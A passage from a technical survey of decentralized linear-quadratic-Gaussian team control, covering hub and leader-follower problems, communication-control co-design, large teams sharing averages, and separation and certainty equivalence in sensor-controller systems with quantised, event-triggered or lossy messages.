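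If a common shock that the hub cannot see affected both agents, their deviations would have some correlation c. The best local gain would be (1 + c)/(2 + c), which is 0.5 at c = 0 and 0.6 at c = 0.5. The gain would therefore depend on the noise, as the private gains do under one-step delayed sharing, where the agents observe the same state. Afshari and Mahajan ask whether their results extend to delayed sharing and to minor agents who influence each other. The one-step example shows that the gains are not noise-free in general under delayed sharing.

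### Noise that is not Gaussian

In the hub problem, the gains do not depend on the noise, and the agents' estimation errors do not depend on anyone's strategy. Afshari and Mahajan describe this as two-way separation, as in the single-agent problem. The hub's estimate, however, does depend on the common part of the minor agents' rules, because the hub never sees their actions and uses that part to predict them. A Riccati recursion that does not involve the noise determines the common part, so a designer can still work on the estimators and the gains separately.

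The hub's estimate is linear in its data whatever the distribution of the noise. The hub learns nothing about the minor agents' disturbances, so it only updates their average states with linear equations. A minor agent's estimate is usually nonlinear. The agent computes it with a Bayesian filter, which updates the whole conditional density of its state after each observation.

Afshari and Mahajan treat the case of one follower in *Optimal decentralized control of two agent linear system with partial output feedback*. They point out that the estimate alone determines the follower's action, but the follower needs the density to compute the next estimate. In their title, "optimality of linear strategies" refers to strategies linear in the estimates.

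If the follower in the scalar example sees x2 only through Gaussian noise of variance 1, the gains stay the same and the cost rises from 8.533 to 9.283. The noisy sensor added the same 0.75 in the single-agent problem. Now suppose x2(0) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which leaves its mean and variance unchanged. If x1(0) = 0 and the follower's first observation is 3, its estimate of x2 is 0.995 and its best action is −0.60. The best linear rule gives an estimate of 1.5 and an action of −0.90.

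| Follower's estimate | Gains on x2 − x̂2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional mean | 0.6, then 0.5 | 9.228 |
| Best linear estimate | 0.6, then 0.5 | 9.283 |

The best linear strategies differ from the optimal ones only in that each minor agent replaces its conditional mean with the linear least-squares estimate. The hub's strategy is the same in both cases. In the earlier one-shot team, by contrast, a two-valued unknown also changed the optimal gain, because each agent had to predict how the other would respond to its own private data.

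In their later work on linear controllers, Afshari and Mahajan borrow a distinction from the control theorist Jan Willems between two approaches. The first assumes that the system's random variables are Gaussian, while the second drops that assumption and allows only linear processing of the data. Both lead to the same filter, but the resulting strategy is the best of all strategies under the first approach and only the best linear one under the second.

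### When the leader's own data are noisy

The hub model still requires everyone to see the hub's state exactly. Lessard and Lall (2013), in *Optimal Control of Two-Player Systems with Output Feedback*, drop this requirement. In their two-player model, the leader has only noisy observations, which the follower receives along with its own. Each player still estimates the state of the whole system from the data it has and applies fixed gains to the estimates, and the follower also runs a copy of the leader's estimator. Most of the gains come from four standard Riccati equations. The remaining estimation and control gains depend on each other, so they have to be found together by solving a small system of linear equations.

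A small example shows how the dependence arises. A leader and a follower try to cancel a state a, which has mean 0 and variance 1. At the first step the follower sees a exactly and the leader sees nothing. The follower chooses u2 = −ka, which leaves (1 − k)a. At the second step the leader sees y = a + v, where v has variance 1, and chooses u1. The cost is the mean of (a + u2 + u1)² + u2² + u1².

The leader's best action is minus half its estimate of what is left. Its estimate of a is y/2, so its estimate of what is left is ℓy, with

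ℓ = (1 − k)/2.

The follower expects the leader to choose −(ℓ/2)a, since y is a plus noise with mean zero. Its own best gain is therefore

k = 1/2 − ℓ/4.

The estimation gain ℓ depends on the control gain k because the leader must allow for an action it did not see. The control gain depends on the estimation gain because the follower knows something about what the leader will see and can partly predict its response. Solving both equations gives k = 3/7 and ℓ = 2/7, with a cost of 0.429. If the follower used the full-information gain of 1/3 instead, the cost would rise to 0.444, even if the leader adjusted its estimator to match.

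| Variance of the leader's noise | Control gain k | Estimation gain ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 0.133 |

If the leader always sees its own state exactly, the only thing it could not predict in its next observation is the new disturbance to that state, which the follower cannot predict either. The leader learns nothing from this disturbance about the follower's private information, so it never has to correct for actions it did not see.

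The coupling makes the design less modular but adds little computation. *Structural Results and Explicit Solution for Two-Player LQG Systems* (2013), by Lessard and Nayyar, solves the discrete-time, finite-horizon version. It identifies a fixed-size summary for each player, and computing the solution takes about as much effort as it would for a single agent with all the data.

Some work on such teams had already claimed a separation principle. *A separation principle for distributed control* (Rantzer, 2006) considers several controllers with access to different measurements, and extends an earlier solution for visible states to noisy ones. An estimator must not use measurements that its agent does not have. The accuracy of an estimate generally depends on how the noise of the sensors it uses is correlated with the disturbances, but not on the correlations for sensors it does not use. Rantzer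 therefore requires each estimate to be insensitive to the covariances that belong to its missing sensors.

A year later, in *On Prize Mechanisms in Linear Quadratic Team Theory*, Rantzer (2007) noted that earlier work had turned the optimal design into a finite-dimensional convex problem. He introduced an iterative procedure that lets the agents improve their behaviour without a central coordinator or a model of the whole system.

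### Riccati equations when agents can buy extra sharing

All these teams have a fixed information structure. In *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026), the agents start from a fixed pattern of sharing but can share more, subject to a penalty. They choose the schedule of extra messages in advance. For each schedule, the remaining problem is an ordinary LQG team problem with noisy observations throughout, and You and Zhang derive Riccati equations for it.

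You and Zhang start from the method with an imagined coordinator, in which the conditional distribution generally depends on the strategies and the search for private gains may not be convex. They first add to the common information every state-changing action that the agents could already work out from it. This doesn't change what the team can achieve, but it makes the conditional distribution Gaussian and independent of the strategies, with a covariance that a designer can compute beforehand. A Riccati recursion then gives the gain on the common estimate, and at each step a convex quadratic minimisation that uses the covariance gives the private gains.

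In one worked example, two agents each act twice and normally share observations one step late. Sharing an observation immediately adds 0.2 to the total cost. Of the 16 possible schedules, the best has agent 1 share its first observation immediately and agent 2 its second. Its control cost is 45.947 and its total cost is 46.347.

Besides perfect memory, the method needs three conditions:

- The starting pattern is partially nested.
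- An action that has no effect on the state does not appear in anyone's later data.
- An action that does affect the state also affects some other agent's next observation.

The conditions are restrictive because together they imply that all the data behind an effective action become common to the whole team one step later. One-step delayed sharing satisfies them, but the leader-follower problem does not, because the follower's effect on x2 never appears in the leader's data. You and Zhang's equations therefore do not cover the chains and hubs above, and their paper leaves systems with separate states for each agent to future work.

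You and Zhang show with counterexamples what can go wrong when one condition fails and the others hold.

An agent can send a message through an action that has no cost and does not affect the state. For example, agent 1 sees two independent random numbers, each with variance 1, and agent 2, who has no observations of its own, has to match both. Agent 2 can see agent 1's action at no cost, while any other sharing of information costs 1. Agent 1 can encode both numbers in the action without loss, roughly by interleaving their digits, so the team's cost is 0. A linear rule can send only one combination of the two numbers, so its cost is at least 1.

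Agent 1 now sees one number, with variance 1/4, and the team's loss includes the square of agent 1's idle action. Unless that action is always 0, agent 1 can halve it and agent 2 can double what it reads, which gives agent 2 the same information and lowers the loss. The loss can therefore be made as close to 0 as one likes. No optimal strategy exists, because an action that is always 0 conveys nothing and leaves a loss of 1/4.

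**Sharing an observation without the data behind it.** Agent 1 sees the initial state and shifts it, as in Witsenhausen's counterexample, then gets a noisy reading of the result. Agent 2 sees nothing, so no action affects its data and the information pattern is partially nested. If agent 1 can share the reading, but not the initial state, without adding to the team's cost, the problem becomes Witsenhausen's. With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best cost without sharing is 0.96, and the best known strategy with sharing reduces it to 0.17. The team should therefore share the reading, even though the optimal strategy is then no longer linear.

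If the starting information pattern is not partially nested and extra sharing is heavily penalized, the team will not share enough to make the pattern partially nested, so it also ends up with a problem like Witsenhausen's.

The agents could also decide whether to share after seeing their data. The decision may then reveal something about the data, which can destroy partial nestedness. You and Zhang avoid this by letting the sharing decision depend only on common information and past sharing decisions. The conditional distribution then remains Gaussian, and dynamic programming can work with its mean but must also track past sharing decisions.

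### Large teams that share an average

A team can have a tractable linear optimum even when its information is not partially nested. *Deep Structured Teams in Arbitrary-Size Linear Networks* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2021) studies teams whose agents affect one another only through weighted averages of their states and actions. The agents have independent noise and the same dynamics apart from their weights. Each agent sees its own noisy observations and the average of all agents' observations. With three or more agents, no agent can recover another's observations from the average, and the information is nonclassical.

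The solution replaces the n states with their average and each agent's deviation from it. The average and the deviations then evolve separately, the cost has no cross terms between them, and the two parts of the noise are independent. The average needs one Riccati equation and one Kalman filter, and the deviations need another pair. The size of these equations does not grow with the number of agents.

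Take a one-shot case with equal weights. Each agent has an independent state x_i with variance 1 and sees y_i = x_i + v_i, with noise of variance 1. The cost is the average over the agents of (x_i + u_i)² + u_i², plus the square of the average of x_i + u_i. Let ȳ be the average observation. The optimal rule is

u_i = −(1/4)(y_i − ȳ) − (1/3)ȳ.

An agent who could see every observation would choose the same action, because the pooled-data optimum uses only the two numbers that each agent has. Sharing the rest of the data would therefore not help. The same holds when the problem extends over time, so signalling cannot improve this team's performance, even though the information structure allows it.

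Arabneydi and Aghdam also consider large teams. The average of n independent disturbances has a variance proportional to 1/n, so the average state of a very large team is almost predictable in advance. Each agent can then replace the observed average with its expected value and act on its own observations alone, with a loss that goes to zero as n grows.

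## Teams of a sensor and a controller

In many control systems, a sensor observes the state and sends messages to a controller, which acts on the messages it receives. The channel limits these messages, for example by restricting each one to a short list of symbols or by requiring the sensor to stay silent most of the time. Grüne, Hirche and colleagues, in *A stochastic approach to event-based control*, treat the sensor and controller as a two-person team whose common cost is the quadratic control cost plus a penalty for each message.

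As in Witsenhausen's counterexample, the information is nonclassical because the controller does not know the state that the sensor measured. But here the controller can still use the certainty-equivalent rule if the sensor chooses its messages in the right way.

### Why the controller might want a different state

Suppose the sensor sends the exact state if it is more than 1.6 from zero and otherwise stays silent. If the state is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.7, the sensor sends a message 2% of the time when the mean is 0, 50% of the time when it is 1.6 and 98% of the time when it is 3. The controller's action moves the mean, so it affects how likely a message is and how accurate the next estimate will be. This dual effect gives the controller a reason to keep the state away from zero.

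*Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) gives a small example of the effect with quantised messages (messages from a finite list). The state starts at 2, which both agents know. After the first action u(0), the state is x(1) = 2 + u(0) + w(0), where the noise w(0) has standard deviation 0.7. The sensor then reports whether x(1) is below −1.6, between −1.6 and 1.6, or above 1.6, and the controller acts once more. In the cost, the final squared state has weight 1, and x(1)² and the squared actions each have weight 0.01.

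The certainty-equivalent first action is −1.33, which leaves x(1) with a mean of 0.67. The middle message is then by far the most likely, so the controller learns little from it. If the disturbance is normal, the best first action is about −0.50. It leaves the mean at 1.50, close to a threshold, so the controller learns from the message roughly which half of the distribution the state is in. This lowers the error variance from 0.327 to 0.180 and the cost from 0.850 to 0.726.

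### Subtracting the known actions

The sensor can provide the same accuracy without help from the controller because it knows u(0) and can shift its thresholds by the amount that the action shifts the state.

| Sensor's thresholds | First action | Error variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 and 1.6 | −1.33 (certainty-equivalent) | 0.327 | 0.850 |
| −1.6 and 1.6 | −0.50 (best for these thresholds) | 0.180 | 0.726 |
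| −2.43 and 0.77 | −1.33 (certainty-equivalent) | 0.180 | 0.705 |
| 0.24 and 1.10 (best) | −1.33 (certainty-equivalent) | 0.093 | 0.619 |

The thresholds in the third row are those in the second, shifted by the difference between the two actions. The estimate is equally accurate in both rows, but in the third the controller can choose its action solely for its effect on the state.

Molin and Hirche (2013), in *On the Optimality of Certainty Equivalence for Event-triggered Control Systems*, give a general proof along these lines:

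1. Start with any pair of strategies. The sensor knows which messages it has sent and how the controller responds to them, so it can compute every past action.
2. Subtract the effect of those actions from the state. What remains depends only on the initial state and the disturbances.
3. Rewrite the sensor's rule as a function of this remainder, so that it sends the same message as before in every outcome.
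4. Hold the rewritten rule fixed and let only the controller's strategy vary. The messages no longer respond to the actions, so the estimation error doesn't either.
5. The cost then splits as it does for a single agent, so the certainty-equivalent rule is the controller's best response.
6. The new pair therefore costs no more than the original one. Express the sensor's rule as a function of the state again.

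The rule must stay fixed in step 4. The thresholds ±1.6 can also be written as thresholds for the disturbance, −3.6 − u(0) and −0.4 − u(0), but these change with the action, and the dual effect remains. Rabi and colleagues make this point with a similar example.

Some sensor rules thus produce a dual effect, but the team can avoid them without losing performance. Derpich and Yüksel's weaker condition covers such cases, since a set of strategies without a dual effect contains an optimal strategy.

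### Quantised messages and a dispute about the proof

Yüksel (2014), in *Jointly Optimal LQG Quantization and Control Policies for Multi-Dimensional Systems*, proved the result for a linear system with a vector state, Gaussian noise and a noiseless channel that carries one of a fixed number of symbols per step. In at least one optimal sensor-controller pair, the sensor subtracts the effect of past actions before it quantises, and the controller adds the effect back and uses the usual Riccati gains. If the sensor's observations are noisy, it first runs a Kalman filter and then quantises the filter's estimate.

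The controller's estimate is still hard to compute. The controller learns from each message only that the state lies in some region, so the state's conditional distribution is not Gaussian and its mean is a nonlinear function of the messages.

Rabi and colleagues proved separation for quantised messages, for exact messages at irregular times and for messages with added channel noise. They also wrote that the arguments in twelve earlier papers, including Yüksel's, were insufficient because of the dual effect. Yüksel (2019), in *A Note on the Separation of Optimal Quantization and Control Policies*, replied that this misdescribed his result, and gave a longer version of the proof with no new assumptions. The proof first shows that the sensor can choose its quantiser from the conditional distribution of the state given past messages. It then works backwards in time, shifting each quantiser's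 regions by the effect of the earlier actions.

Rabi and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the sensor reports only the sign of the state at each step. The error then depends on the action, so the single-agent argument fails. Yüksel answers that this sensor rule lies outside the class his proof uses, but that is hard to reconcile with his definition, which seems to allow a fixed threshold. A better answer is that the counterexample fixes the sensor's rule, whereas in the theorem the team chooses both strategies. The two sides agree on the theorem, and Molin and Hirche's argument also proves it for quantised messages.

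### Choosing when to send

In event-triggered control, the sensor sends either the exact state or nothing, depending on the data. Molin and Hirche cover three versions of the problem: a penalty per message, a fixed maximum number of messages, and a limit on the average number. The disturbances are independent with mean zero and finite covariance, but need not be Gaussian. In all three versions, some optimal pair of sensor and controller policies has a certainty-equivalent controller, even if the sensor's observations are noisy.

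This is compatible with an earlier finding, reported in *Value of Information in Feedback Control* (2018), that certainty equivalence holds if and only if the trigger does not depend on the control strategy, because a team that chooses the trigger can always choose one that meets this condition. If the designer has fixed the trigger in advance, it may not meet the condition. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) treats that case, and gives an upper bound on the loss from certainty equivalence instead of a proof that it is optimal.

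### The sensor's own problem

Certainty equivalence solves only the controller's half of the problem. The sensor still has to minimise the communication cost plus a weighted sum of the controller's squared estimation errors. The weights are the K(t)ᵀS(t)K(t) from the single-agent cost. In the scalar example with two actions and all cost weights equal to 1, they are 0.9 at time 0 and 0.5 at time 1, so an error at time 0 adds almost twice as much to the total cost as an equal error at time 1. The designer therefore needs the control gains before designing the sensor's rule, but can compute the gains without knowing that rule.

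This remaining problem is difficult because the best rule depends on how the controller interprets each message, and the best interpretation depends on the rule. Yüksel formulates it as a dynamic program whose state is a probability distribution and whose actions are quantisers. He proves that an optimal quantiser exists when the choice is restricted to quantisers in which the states that share a message form a convex set, but this restriction may raise the cost. For event-triggered sending, *A Linear Programming Framework for Optimal Event-Triggered LQG Control* (2025) replaces a nonlinear program over yes-or-no decisions with a linear one, which makes the optimisation up to 100,000 times faster.

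A small case has an exact solution. The state, with the effects of control subtracted, starts at 0. Disturbances of variance 1 move it before time 1 and again before time 2. The sensor may send the state once, and errors at the two times count equally. If the sensor sends at time 1, the total squared error is 1 on average, from the second disturbance. If it sends at time 2, the only error is the one at time 1.

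Let m be the controller's estimate of the first disturbance w when no message arrives at time 1. The sensor should send at time 1 if (w − m)² exceeds 1, and the cost is the mean of the smaller of (w − m)² and 1. For normal noise, the cost is lowest at m = 0. The sensor then sends if |w| > 1, and the cost is 0.516, compared with 1 for sending at a fixed time.

### Does silence carry information?

The rule in this example is symmetric, so silence does not change the controller's estimate. Lipsa and Martins proved in 2011 that a symmetric threshold is optimal for scalar systems with normal noise and a penalty for each message. According to Molin and Hirche, the corresponding result for higher-order systems remained unproven.

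Etcibasi, Koksal and Ekici (2026), in *Separation is Optimal for LQR under Intermittent Feedback*, set out to prove that symmetric rules are optimal much more generally. Their system is scalar, and the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, with finite variance and a distribution symmetric about zero. The sensor sees the state exactly and may send it in only a limited share of the steps, and each message arrives after a fixed delay of at least one step. Their proof goes as follows:

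1. For a given sending rule, the single-agent solution carries over to the controller, which leaves the sensor a sum of squared estimation errors to minimise.
2. Under a symmetric rule the error evolves without reference to the actions. It grows with each disturbance, and when a message arrives it shrinks to what has accumulated during the delay.
3. A backward argument compares symmetric rules with all others and concludes that a symmetric rule is best.
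4. A dynamic program gives the rule itself: send if the disturbance accumulated since the last message exceeds a threshold that depends on the time and the number of messages left.

Step 3 fails for some noise that meets all the assumptions. In the example with one message, let each disturbance be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose the sensor sends at time 1 only if the disturbance was +1. If the sensor is silent, the controller knows the disturbance was −1. There is therefore no error at time 1 in either case, and half of the time the sensor still has its message for time 2.

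| Rule at time 1 | Cost, disturbance ±1 | Cost, normal disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Always send | 1 | 1 |
| Send if the disturbance is more than 1 from zero | 1 | 0.516 |
| Send if the disturbance is positive | 0.5 | 0.682 |

With two-valued noise, no symmetric rule has a cost below 1. A delay adds the same unavoidable error to every rule, so it does not change the comparison.

The proof averages the squared error over the wrong set of outcomes. It includes all outcomes since the last message, and under that average any shift in the controller's estimate increases the error. But this error occurs only if the sensor has stayed silent. The shifted estimate is the correct mean over the silent outcomes, so it reduces the error.

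Certainty equivalence still holds because the argument that subtracts past actions does not use symmetry. The controller still applies the Riccati gain to its conditional mean, though it may have to update that mean when no message comes. The symmetric rule is probably safe for noise with a single peak at zero, since giving up symmetry gains nothing for such noise in the small example. Etcibasi and colleagues simulated normal, uniform and double-exponential noise, none of which has two separate peaks, so their simulations could not have revealed the problem. Molin and Hirche (2012) had already found, in *Event-Triggered Estimation of Linear Systems*, that designing the trigger and the estimator together clearly outperforms a symmetric threshold with linear prediction when the noise has several peaks.

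### Links that fail at random

In some problems, whether a message arrives depends on chance rather than on the sensor. Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar (2016), in *Optimal Local and Remote Controllers with Unreliable Uplink Channels*, study several systems, each with a local controller that observes the system's state exactly. The local controller acts on its system and sends the state to a remote controller over a link that fails with a fixed probability. The remote controller acts on all the systems and passes what it receives to the local controllers, so all the controllers know which messages arrived.

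The information is not partially nested, because a local controller's action affects a state that the remote controller may later see without seeing the data on which the action was based. The optimal strategies are still linear for any independent, zero-mean noise with finite variance. All the agents apply the full-information gain to their common estimate of the state, and each local controller adds a correction for the difference between its actual state and that estimate. Signalling does not help, because the remote controller knows the state exactly whenever a message arrives. It learns nothing from a failed transmission, since failures do not depend on the state.

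The local gain depends on how often the link fails, but not on the noise. *Optimal local and remote controllers with unreliable uplink channels* (2019) derives the gain from a Riccati recursion that averages, at each step, the future cost if the next message gets through and the future cost if it does not. For example, in the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u0(t) + u1(t) + w(t), with all cost weights equal to 1 and two actions per agent, the local controller's first correction cancels 0.574 of the difference if the link fails one time in ten, 0.586 if it fails half the time and 0.600 if it always fails. The local controller corrects less when the link is reliable because the remote controller will probably be able to help at the next step.

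### Where the argument stops

Subtracting past actions also requires that the agents can choose any strategy. If hardware fixes the thresholds at ±1.6 in the quantised example, the best first action remains −0.50. Rabi and colleagues show that separation can also fail if the actions must come from a restricted set, or if the controller can't respond to new messages within a period. Molin and Hirche note the same limitation for a controller that holds its action constant between messages, since one constant action cannot equal −K(t)x̂(t) at every step.

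The sensor must also know what the controller has done. If messages can get lost and the sensor does not learn which ones, it cannot compute the controller's actions, and it sees their effect on the state only mixed with the disturbances. Molin and Hirche report that certainty equivalence remains optimal with lost messages if the sensor receives an immediate, error-free acknowledgement. If acknowledgements are late, the result they cite allows only one unacknowledged message at a time. For noisy channels, Rabi and colleagues likewise assume a perfect return link through which the sensor learns what the controller received. Without such a link, the controller may have a reason to use its actions to signal which messages it received.
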